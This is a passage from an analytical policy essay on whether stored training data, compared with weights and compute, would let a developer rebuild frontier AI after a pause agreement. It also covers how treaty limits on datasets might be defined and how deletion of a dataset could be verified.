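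Although none of the developers had lost the models that wrote this text, their work shows that a model's writing would remain in many other archives if its weights were deleted. But if a frontier model's developer has kept the model's reasoning private, only the developer and perhaps a few contractors would have records of it. Those records would give their holder an advantage over other rebuilders, and a surviving older model could not write equally good reasoning for the hardest problems.

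### Does model-written text degrade its successors?

A common objection is that models trained on model output get worse. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem, known as model collapse. With repeated training on synthetic text, models lose the rarer features of the original data and introduce errors. If the effect were strong, a synthetic archive would be a poor basis for a rebuild.

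A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a developer replaces the old data or adds to it. Suppose someone estimates a quantity from a sample, and the estimate has an error variance of 1. They use the estimate to generate a new sample of the same size, throw the old one away and estimate again. The second estimate carries over the first error and adds another with a variance of 1, so its variance is 2. After *n* estimates, the variance is *n*.

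Now suppose they keep every sample. The second sample is only half of the pool, so its new error counts for half as much and adds 1/4 to the variance. The third adds 1/9. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit and studies how widely the result holds.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) makes the corresponding argument for generative models, that quality collapses when synthetic data replaces real data but not when synthetic data is added to the real data over time. Other researchers had concluded that keeping the real data only delays the decline. The paper argues that their results better fit a decline that levels off than one that continues.

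*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disputes the reassuring view, finding that mixing in real data does not generally remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that the harm can be greater in larger models. But it holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. Developers usually turn to synthetic data when they have run short of good real text, so this is a hard test for it.

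The two sides also use different standards. *Position* (2025) defends the view that accumulating data prevents errors from growing without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* tests whether a mixture of real and synthetic data does as well as the same amount of real data. A mixture could do worse than real data even if its errors stay within a limit.

Researchers have not settled how mixing real and synthetic data affects model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that collapse is inevitable with no real data and that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it, but reports that keeping real data in each round of training can reduce it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing real data with synthetic data leads to collapse in a simple statistical model, and argues that as little as 1% real data changes the outcome.

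Many rounds of replacement, the worst case, are unlikely in a rebuild from an archive because the archive would be fixed, the rebuilder would need to train only one new generation to regain the frontier, and plenty of human text would still be available. Developers can also discard bad output, as DeepSeek did when it kept only correct answers, whereas the calculation above assumes that they keep everything.

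For a single generation, experiments with rewritten web text are more informative than the theory. Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3, while those trained on an equal mix of tutorials and original web text scored 14.3. Mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text beat their best web corpus, and scores were highest at 60–80%. Adding original text mainly restored common-sense abilities, which models learned poorly from the rewritten text. A rebuilder with only a synthetic archive would therefore do better to add ordinary web pages before training.

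## Does keeping data shorten a rebuild as much as keeping weights?

Keeping the weights of a frontier model would get a developer back to the old frontier much sooner than keeping only the data. The saved model could run again as soon as someone loaded it onto suitable chips, whereas a developer with only the data would first have to train a new model, which takes months on a very large cluster. The difference is smaller for a developer who wants to go beyond the old frontier, since the next model will need training data too.

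### Four cases

In the table below, "data" means everything a developer stores except weights, including the corpus, the filtering pipeline, the experiment records and the reinforcement-learning tasks.

| Kept | What can run at once | What the developer must train | What limits progress beyond the old frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and data | The old frontier model | Nothing | Chips, new methods and harder tasks |
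| Weights only | The old frontier model | Nothing | The above, plus a corpus for the next pretraining run |
| Data only | Older or openly released models | A new frontier model, starting with pretraining | Chips, and the time to regain the old frontier first |
| Neither | Older or openly released models | A new frontier model, on replacement data | The above, plus the quality of the replacement data |

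Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. At one byte per weight, a common way to save memory, a model with 1 trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte and could fit on sixteen H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to that size outside monitored facilities, so someone with stored weights might be able to run a very large model for a few users at a time without a declared data centre.

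Stored data would be of little use on a cluster of 16 H100s. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 2,500 years to complete a run of that size.

A developer who had lost the weights could still start from an openly released model. *AI breakout time*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, puts the best of these six to eight months behind the leading closed models. The developer could give the open model more post-training with stored tasks and reasoning records, much as DeepSeek did with smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. This would be quicker than a full rebuild, but the result might still fall short of the old frontier if the open model was smaller or had learned less in pretraining.

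Which weights a developer keeps also matters. A developer with the pretrained checkpoint could repeat post-training using new tasks and methods, while one with only the finished model could train it further but could not easily undo the effects of earlier post-training.

### A simple model of the delay

Two additions to the earlier formula for reconstitution time show what lost data might cost:

*T* = max(*H*, *D*, *S*) + *mC*/*R* + *P*.

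As before, *H* and *D* are the times needed to get chips and data, *R* is the cluster's speed and *P* is the time for post-training and testing. *S* is the time needed to assemble staff with working code. *C* is the compute needed to pretrain on the old corpus, and *m* is the penalty for using a worse corpus, which is 1 if the replacement is just as good. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a real rebuild.

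A rebuilder with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would get about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. As a check, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 103 days on the same number of chips. The difference is mostly due to how efficiently the chips work. Epoch AI cautions that its estimates rely largely on vague public statements from xAI.

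Suppose the developer has lost its corpus and the best replacement is two years behind. If corpora improve by a factor of 1.51 a year, as they did in the 2026 experiment with small models, *m* is 1.51², or 2.28. Training would take about 330 days, 185 more than with the original corpus. The developer could avoid the delay by using 228,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, and a run 2.28 times as large would cost about $630 million more.

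Different assumptions give quite different delays:

| Assumption | Days with the old corpus | Days with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 145 | 330 |
| Smaller gain from data, *m* = 1.6 | 145 | 232 |
| Half the compute goes to reinforcement learning | 145 | 237 |
| Sixteen times as many chips | 9 | 21 |

For a developer who already has a modern recipe, the 2026 experiment implies the smaller gain, a factor of about four over six years or 1.6 over two.

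The next row accounts for the reinforcement learning included in Epoch AI's figure for training Grok 4. A worse web corpus would not directly lengthen this part of the training. If reinforcement learning took half the compute, the penalty would apply only to the other half. The total would then also include part of *P*, so adding the full *P* would count some time twice.

The last row follows from an assumption in Gan's model of a pause that a country's stock of computing doubles every six months even while development stops. After two years, it would have 16 times as much. Gan uses this growth to show how the response window shrinks, but it also means that losing data would delay a rebuild less. With enough chips, a rebuilder could train on worse text and lose less than two weeks. An agreement that froze the number of chips would prevent this.

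Losing the data would add no delay if an equally good replacement was ready before the chips. A worse replacement would make pretraining longer, but the developer could improve it while waiting for chips. The experiments would need some chips, though far fewer than the final run. At the rate of 1.51 times a year, twelve months of work would reduce *m* from 2.28 to 1.51 and cut training from 330 days to 218. If the chips were already available, delaying training to improve the data would make little sense, because a month of work would save only about 11 days of training.

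The formula also leaves out research. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, training compute normally means only the final run. OpenAI's spending on research and development computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, at least ten times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. A rebuilder would not need to repeat most of the many projects this money paid for. But if losing the experiment records forced it to repeat even a tenth of the 2025 research, that would cost about $900 million, more than the extra $630 million for training on the worse corpus.

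Frontier models have also advanced since Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, matching a frontier model from a year after Grok 4 would take five times as long on the same cluster, and the extra time needed because of worse data would grow in proportion.

### Would the penalty be the same at the frontier?

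The least certain number in the example is *m*. It comes from an experiment that used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50 million times less than was used to train Grok 4.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) warns that experiments at a single scale cannot show whether the gain from choosing better data persists, grows or reverses in larger models. The researchers trained 53 models on each dataset, more than 500 in all, with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then predicted test scores at different budgets and compared how much compute each dataset needed to reach the same score. This is a much better way to measure a multiplier than a single test at one size, but the largest budget was still about 83,000 times smaller than Grok 4's.

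Some evidence suggests that small tests are useful guides. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared 57-million-weight models with 760-million-weight models that used 175 times as much compute. When the researchers changed the training data, the small models' errors closely tracked those of the large ones, though how closely depended on the test and the size of the small model. This supports using small models to decide which corpus is better, but it is weaker support for a particular value of *m*, because a corpus could remain better at every size while its advantage shrank.

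Stored text may also run short. At 20 tokens per weight, the ratio in Li and colleagues' comparison of corpora, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with about 2 trillion weights on 41 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as the whole Dolma 3 pool contains. A rebuilder who relied on that pool would have to repeat documents or add text that its makers had rejected.

Repeating data may do more harm in larger training runs. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) fits a formula in which the penalty for reusing documents grows with training compute and shrinks as the number of distinct documents rises. A simpler formula based only on the ratio of the square root of compute to the number of documents badly underestimated the penalty in a run with just 100,000 documents. The paper also suggests that models trained with more compute are more sensitive to documents with similar meanings,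 so text that is varied enough for a small model may be repetitive for a large one.

If this holds for frontier models, losing a very large private corpus could set back a rebuild more than small tests suggest, while losing a small, strictly filtered one could set it back less, because the developer would have had to train on it many times anyway.

Extra text helps only if the developer has enough compute to train on it. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that, with the number of training steps fixed, larger datasets improved very small models at first, but the gains soon levelled off. A rebuilder with a small cluster would therefore lose less from a smaller corpus.

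The formula also assumes that worse data only makes training take longer. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes data curation that speeds up training on a limited budget from curation that gives a lasting gain. If the lost corpus had only sped up training, the rebuilder could make up for its loss with more chips or more time. If it had given a lasting gain, extra training on the worse corpus would never reach the old score, and no finite value of *m* would describe the loss. The paper's experiments used models with up to 1.1 billion weights, and its theory leaves out how models change during training, so they don't establish which kind of gain frontier corpora give.

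### How much data could the weights give back?

A developer who had kept only the weights could use the model to write new training text, solve problems and judge answers. If the model wrote the entire corpus for a successor of its own size, this would take about a third as much arithmetic as training the successor, because producing a token takes roughly two operations per weight and training on one takes six. A much smaller model could write most of the text with less arithmetic, as the experiments with rewritten web pages showed.

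Weights also contain some of the original data, but not much of a pretraining corpus. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-type models could store at most about 3.6 bits of random data per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits based on this and earlier work.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights could store about 45 gigabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes up about 40 terabytes, nearly 900 times as much. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the corpus would be about 90 times too large for the model to store.

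Some documents survive almost complete in a model's weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from a collection that several developers had used for training. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It reproduced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from the opening words. Both books are also among the easiest for a rebuilder to buy.

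Post-training datasets are much smaller, so a model can store a larger share of them. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often fine-tune a model (adapt it with further training) on less than 1 gigabyte of text. The researchers tried to find substitutes for such data using the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The difference shows the direction in which training moved the model, and their program searches public text for documents that would move the original model in a similar direction.

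The main tests used GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million weights. At sorting news articles into four subjects, the model was 80% accurate when trained on the substitutes, compared with 66% for randomly chosen text and 88% for the real training data. The method did less well on other tasks. The substitutes gave 60% accuracy at sorting factual articles into 14 categories, compared with 88% for the real data, and 64% at judging film reviews, compared with 81%. The method finds useful replacements but does not recover the original files, and it needs both the pretrained and the finished weights.

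More direct recovery has worked better. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) had models generate text that closely resembled their own post-training data. The researchers collected about 930,000 examples from an OLMo 2 model, filtered them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and used them to train another model from the same family. The table compares this model with one they trained on the original data.

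| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| IFE (following instructions) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

Training on the recovered data gave about the same results on most tests but much worse results on following instructions, probably because too few of the recovered examples covered that skill. The researchers suggest adding other data to fill the gap.

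Barbero and colleagues also recovered reinforcement-learning problems. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on 57,000 mathematics problems, had it generate new ones, and trained a copy of the original model on 57,000 of those. The copy scored close to the first model on four mathematics tests. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers and does not directly teach it to repeat the questions.

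The experiments cover only open models, because a company that serves a closed model controls the format of users' input. This limit would not apply to a developer who held the weights, since they would control that format. The kind of task is a more important limit, because the mathematics problems consist of only a question and an answer, while a coding task also needs a working copy of the software and a set of tests. The experiments do not show that a model could reproduce those from memory.

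Weights can therefore replace part of the post-training data but very little of the corpus. This is convenient for a developer who has lost both kinds of data, because web text is the easiest part to collect again.

Data can replace weights more completely than weights can replace data, but doing so requires a full training run. Even with the same corpus, the new model would differ from the old one, so the developer would have to repeat safety tests and fix new faults.

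### Weights, compute or data?

*AI breakout time* argues for controlling weights. It proposes that states set the limit on permitted models by estimating how long a skilled team would need to get from the best permitted model to one with dangerous capabilities, and that this should be at least two to three years. The essay predicts that progress will speed up as models approach the danger point, because current models help researchers build better ones, so a pause at a high level of capability would leave little time to catch someone who resumed. It recommends destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

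Gan's model includes a similar effect. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, multiplied by a factor that rises with the capability of the best model. Quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Gan assumes that the capability factor increases tenfold between a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Deleting the best weights would reduce this factor, so research would slow even if every chip remained.

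The case for destroying weights is weaker if the data and chips survive. The essay does not address surviving data. In the example above, a developer with the old corpus and 100,000 H100s could retrain a model of Grok 4's size in about 145 days, plus post-training. Deleting the weights would delay dangerous capabilities by roughly that long, far less than the two to three years the essay calls for. Limits on chips, which the essay also proposes, would have to provide most of the remaining delay.

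The evidence for ranking compute first comes mainly from studies of past progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, depended on training compute, release date and developer. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The training compute of the top models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while shared technical progress had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

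Data could account for more than the remaining 10–20%. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute with the usual rule of thumb, which counts training tokens as well as weights. Models trained with more compute often had more text too, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the benefit of a larger corpus. The effect of better datasets could also be included in several of their other categories, such as shared progress and differences between developers.

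A rebuild also has a fixed target, unlike the race to produce the next best model. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency mattered much more for fixed targets. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. Much of the knowledge behind these efficiency gains would survive the deletion of files, because people have published it or remember it.

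The results also suggest that a good archive would not guarantee an efficient rebuild. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. The spread probably reflects differences in purpose and fine-tuning, as well as both successful and failed experiments.

The compute estimate can also show how much accuracy a rebuilder would lose by using worse data without training for longer. In the study, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Using a corpus with an *m* of 2.28 would be like having 2.28 times less compute, so a model that would have scored 80% if trained on the old corpus would score about 75% if trained on the replacement. For some purposes, a state might accept that loss rather than wait another six months.

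The study also misses an important exception because its data predate GPT-5. The top model in its last period was GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was more capable but, according to Epoch AI, used less training compute because OpenAI had found that more post-training gave a better return. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to increase training compute again once the company learned how to use more of it in post-training.

There appears to be no published argument that stored data would matter more than weights or compute for going beyond the old frontier after a pause. The closest claims are about past progress. Barbero and colleagues write that better training data often improves capabilities, and the 2026 experiment found larger gains from newer corpora than from newer model recipes. Both support the value of finding better data, but an archive contains the data that produced the old frontier, so a developer would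 usually need to train a larger model on it or add something new to get further. The hardest stored tasks are an exception, because the old model could rarely solve them.

Keeping the weights fairly clearly does the most to speed a return to the old frontier, followed by keeping compute and then data. In the example, training without the old weights takes 145 days on 100,000 H100s. Reducing the cluster to 10,000 would increase that to about four years, while losing a two-year lead in data would increase it to 330 days. The order would change only if the lost corpus had given a lasting gain that the rebuilder could not replace.

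Compute probably still matters most for advancing beyond the old model, but weights and data are harder to rank. A developer with the old model but no archive could start improving it immediately and use it to write and test harder tasks, while a developer with the archive but no model would have to retrain first. The archive would become more valuable when the developer with the model needed to pretrain a successor, especially if the archive held private records or expert work that neither the web nor the old model could supply.

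## Could a limit on datasets be defined?

States could define a workable limit on some kinds of stored data, such as reinforcement-learning tasks and records of a deleted model's reasoning. A limit on pretraining corpora would be much harder to define, because developers would need much of the same text to train the smaller models that a pause agreement allows.

Hausenloy and colleagues explain that data is hard to regulate because it is easy to copy, share and store, and can be encrypted when it is sent. Once data is online, its owner often cannot keep others from getting it. A developer can also generate synthetic data in private, without buying or collecting anything that a regulator might notice.

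These problems are worse for some data than for others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that no single set of rules fits every type, and rates owners' ability to exclude others from training corpora as "variable". Nobody could keep Common Crawl's public archive from a rebuilder, but a company can withhold tasks it has never shared.

### Existing proposals for governing data

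Hausenloy and colleagues propose several ways to govern the data used to train frontier models, mainly to stop models from gaining dangerous abilities. Some would also apply to stored data.

Under one proposed reporting rule, developers and data vendors would disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor, including the size, sources and filtering methods. But the duty would fall only on developers training models above some threshold. A company that had stopped training during a pause might not have to report its data, however much it held. A pause agreement would have to apply the duty to anyone who possessed the data.

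The security rule proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would already cover stored data. Developers would protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, with the same access controls, encryption and audits that they use for weights. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that someone who stole the pretraining data could recreate the model or build one that performs about as well. Better security would protect the data from theft, but its owner could still use it to rebuild a model after a pause.

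Another proposal is that vendors verify their customers' identities and tell the government who is asking for certain datasets. This would not affect data a developer already had, but it could expose a developer that was replacing deleted tasks, because a large order would appear in the vendor's records. The developer could avoid the check by hiring its own experts or by buying from vendors in a country without the rule.

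Their other main proposals would do little about an archive. One is to hide markers in sensitive documents so that developers can find and exclude them, and another is to make developers filter out harmful content before training.

### Five possible units

A limit also needs a unit. The table gives an invented clause for each of five units, along with a dataset the clause would wrongly cover and one it would miss.

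| Unit | Sample clause | Would catch wrongly | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No one may keep more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. | The 15-trillion-token corpus for Llama 3 8B, a small model | DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 training examples |
| Subject | No one may keep a dataset made up mainly of mathematics, code or AI research. | A public library of free software | DCLM-Baseline, which is general web text |
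| Origin | No one may keep text written by a model that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. | A deleted model's harmful answers, kept for safety research | Coding tasks written by people |
| Purpose | No one may keep a dataset assembled for training a prohibited model. | A frontier corpus that a court has ordered its owner to preserve | A similar corpus assembled for smaller models |
| Measured effect | No one may keep a dataset with a compute multiplier above 2 over a reference corpus. | Harmless text that happens to resemble the test questions | Tasks too hard for the test model |

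### Why small datasets defeat a size limit

Size is the easiest of these to measure, but it separates permitted models from prohibited ones poorly. By the usual rule of thumb, training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow a run using that much compute with inspectors' approval. DeepSeek-V3's corpus was slightly smaller, at 14.8 trillion tokens, but training the model used about three times as much compute as the draft allows.

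The reason is that the amount of text grows more slowly than the compute. A developer who trains on *D* tokens at 20 tokens per weight gets a model with *D*/20 weights, so by the rule of thumb the training compute is

*C* = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3*D*².

The number of tokens therefore grows with the square root of compute. A run at the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 1.8 trillion tokens. A run the size of Grok 4's, with 500 times as much compute, would use 41 trillion, about 22 times as many. Hausenloy and colleagues write that data needs rise roughly in proportion to compute, which would make a size limit look more precise than it is. Developers also train many small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, so dataset size is an even less reliable sign of how much compute a run uses.

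A size limit would also miss small datasets that are unusually valuable. DeepSeek-R1's examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, and s1 improved a model with only 1,000 examples. A limit of 4 billion tokens would catch DeepSeek's set, but it would also prohibit the data for models that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored. The draft lets anyone carry out a training run just below 10²² FLOP without approval, and a run of about that size needs roughly 183 billion tokens at 20 tokens per weight.

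Developers could also shrink a corpus to fit under a limit and lose little. In Li and colleagues' test of deduplication, a version with 1.3 trillion tokens scored about as well as one with 3.9 trillion. A size limit would encourage developers to make smaller datasets more valuable, which is already the purpose of filtering. It would leave the same loophole that *Data-Centric AI Governance* finds in rules based on model size.

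### Subject, origin, purpose and effect

Limiting datasets by subject makes sense when the danger comes from a particular subject, such as the design of biological weapons. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss licences and background checks for people who want access to dangerous datasets. But a model's general ability does not come from one subject. In Longpre and colleagues' test with the Pile, broad web text mattered most.

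Defining the limit by origin is more promising for post-training data, because developers may have records of how the data was made. But the clause in the table would apply to everyone who had downloaded Nvidia's public Nemotron data, because that data includes answers from DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The parties could exempt data that was already public when they signed. If they exempted all public data, a developer could escape the limit by publishing its archive, which would also help everyone else trying to rebuild.

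A rule based on purpose comes closer to what the parties care about, but the same corpus can train a permitted model or a prohibited one. Scher and colleagues handle a similar problem in their draft rules on training by presuming that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and breaks the training limits was aiming for superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. A data clause could likewise presume that any large undeclared dataset was meant for prohibited training. That would encourage developers to declare their datasets, but a developer could still honestly declare a corpus for small models and later use it for a large one.

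A limit based on a dataset's measured effect on training would come closest to capturing what matters in a rebuild. An inspector could train one small model on the dataset and another on a public reference corpus, then calculate the dataset's compute multiplier. The tests would take little compute. Li and colleagues' smallest trials took 26 hours on one H100, so testing 1,000 datasets at that scale would take about 11 days on 100 H100s.

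However, the result would depend on how the inspector ran the test, just as DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over C4 depended on the score chosen. The clause would have to specify the model recipe, the reference corpus, the tests and the compute budget, and developers could then look for valuable data that did badly under those conditions. The hardest reinforcement-learning tasks would show no effect, because a small model would never solve them. The tests would also rank datasets by their usefulness for training, and that ranking would help a rebuilder who obtained it.

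### What the draft agreement covers

The draft by Scher and colleagues does not limit stored data, though it mentions data in several places. Only one of its two published versions clearly restricts research into better data curation.

Article II of the draft agreement defines pretraining as the run that first optimises a model's weights "using large-scale datasets". It sets no token threshold for "large-scale" and does not restrict any dataset. The definition helps to separate pretraining from post-training, which the draft would cap at 10²³ FLOP (a tenth of the general limit) for models that existed before the agreement.

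The same article's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes data curation and data generation. But in this version, the article on restricted research does not use that term. It restricts improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. A new filtering method would be restricted if its effect was large enough. A filter that saved 10% of the compute probably would not be, although the commentary says the ban needs to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train.

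The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, written as a treaty. Article II of the treaty has the same list of methods, and Article VIII restricts any improvement to them that would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. This clearly covers research on data curation, even if the gain in efficiency is small.

Both research articles are about improving methods. A developer who ran an old filtering pipeline on new web pages, or paid experts to write more tasks of a familiar kind, would not be improving a method. Neither article clearly prevents either activity, so developers might be able to add to their archives throughout the pause.

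The version by Scher and colleagues addresses chip stockpiling. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could limit yearly chip production so that no country built up a reserve before withdrawing. It has no equivalent rule for data. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (artificial superintelligence). The draft does not define these assets, and its only example is chipmaking equipment. Even if the parties agreed that a corpus counts, a country could surrender one copy and keep another.

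The parties could probably extend the research restrictions to curation without amending the agreement. The draft lets its technical body change the boundaries of restricted research, though either country on the council can veto a change. In an urgent case, the director alone could change them for 30 days. A limit on storage would go beyond research, so it would probably need a formal amendment, which requires the council's consensus.

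### Rules that already classify data

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including its size. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. For text, providers choose from three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

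These bands are too wide for a limit. DeepSeek-R1's examples would be in the same band as Dolma 3's main mix, which has about 1,400 times as many tokens. Developers may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, which could exclude user logs that grow every day. According to datos.gob.es (2025), Spain's open-data portal, the size section gives enough detail to understand the extent of the training without revealing trade secrets.

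The EU summary template would be more useful to a pause agreement as a model for declarations. It has separate entries for text, images, audio and video, and sorts sources into six main categories. Inspectors bound to secrecy could ask for exact figures under the same headings. They would also have to ask about unused data, because the EU summary covers only data used to train a model.

An American rule comes closer to a limit. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) prohibits or restricts certain data transactions with particular countries and people. For personal data, the rule applies above a threshold that varies by data type. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, a guide for staff and researchers, gives thresholds of 100 Americans for genomic data, 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints,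 and 10,000 for health or financial records. The law firm Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* gives a threshold of 100,000 for identifiers such as names linked to Social Security numbers.

A pause agreement could also give each type of data its own unit and threshold. It might count web text in trillions of tokens, reinforcement-learning tasks in thousands and reasoning records in hundreds. This would avoid the main fault of a single size limit, which counts a token of advertising the same as a token of expert reasoning.

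The American rule also makes it harder to avoid the thresholds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.205* (2025) adds together all covered transactions between the same two parties over 12 months, so a seller cannot stay below the thresholds by splitting a dataset into small deliveries. Occidental College notes that the rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data. A pause agreement would need similar provisions, or a developer could divide its archive among subsidiaries.

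But counting people is easier than counting training data. A developer could combine several reinforcement-learning tasks into one to stay below a threshold, and tasks vary widely in price. Also, the American rule covers transactions and does not limit how much data a company may keep, so it would be a better precedent for a ban on sending training data abroad than for a limit on storage.

### Reasons to keep data

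Any limit would need exceptions, and the largest would be for permitted models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could allow training runs above the cap for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A developer with permission to train a model like Llama 3 8B would have a good reason to keep 15 trillion tokens of training data. An exception for permitted training would therefore let developers keep most of the public text in their frontier corpora.

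Safety researchers need data too. They can use it to investigate where a model learned some behaviour, and they may need harmful text to teach a model to recognise it. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of racist content, which a model may have to see to detect and counter racism. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine training data to check that nobody was training AI for especially dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research.

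Courts may also require a company to preserve its data. Hausenloy and colleagues mention copyright lawsuits in which the training files could be important evidence. If a pause agreement required a developer to delete those files, it could destroy evidence that the plaintiffs needed.

Enforcing the agreement might also require the data. One method in the draft for checking how a party has used its chips is to rerun the declared work and compare the results. Inspectors could not do this for a training run if the developer had deleted the training data. A deletion rule would have to delay deletion until inspectors had finished, or let them keep a copy under seal.

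These exceptions would be easier to manage for a short list of unreleased post-training data than for whole corpora. The list could include reinforcement-learning tasks and reasoning records from models above the training cap, with a separate threshold for each and declared exceptions for evidence and safety research. Developers of small permitted models would lose some useful training material but could still use public text and tasks. However, the data on this list is also some of the easiest to hide, since all of DeepSeek-R1's examples would fit on a cheap memory card.

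## Could the deletion or sealing of a dataset be verified?

Inspectors could verify what happened to one copy of a dataset, but not that it was the only copy. Verifying an agreement to delete data would therefore depend mostly on indirect evidence from the people who had handled the data and the chips needed to use it.

### How little space the data takes

Even a corpus of 15 trillion tokens fits on a few large disks at four bytes per token. Other things a rebuilder would want take up much less space.

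| Item | Size | Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes | 13 hours |
| Model with 1 trillion weights, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 training examples | 17 gigabytes | 14 seconds |

Weights are easier to keep than the corpus, so an agreement to delete models has the same problem as an agreement to delete data.

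Chips are much harder to overlook than stored data. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example of a rebuild draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and inspectors can look for a building that uses that much electricity. They can't tell by looking at a disk on a shelf whether it holds a frontier corpus or a film collection.

A search can prove that a copy exists, but a search that finds nothing only makes one less likely. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30% chance that a developer kept a secret copy, and that their search would find such a copy with probability *d*. If they find nothing, the remaining chance is

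0.3(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.3*d*).

Suppose inspectors think there is a 30% chance that a hidden copy exists. If their search had a 90% chance of finding such a copy, finding nothing would lower that estimate to 4%, but if it had only a 10% chance, the estimate would fall only to 28%. The second case is probably more realistic for a few disks that could be anywhere in a large country, so inspectors might learn almost nothing from a long and expensive search.

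### Deletion in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Courts have already ordered AI companies to delete training data, and the largest case shows that they have checked little. Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for copying their books. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. It kept both in a central library and planned to "store everything forever", including books it had decided never to use for training again.

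The judge ruled that training models on the books was fair use, which copyright law permits. But he treated the permanent library as a separate use, and fair use did not excuse filling it with pirated copies. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, points out that after this ruling, a larger pirated collection meant greater liability for Anthropic.

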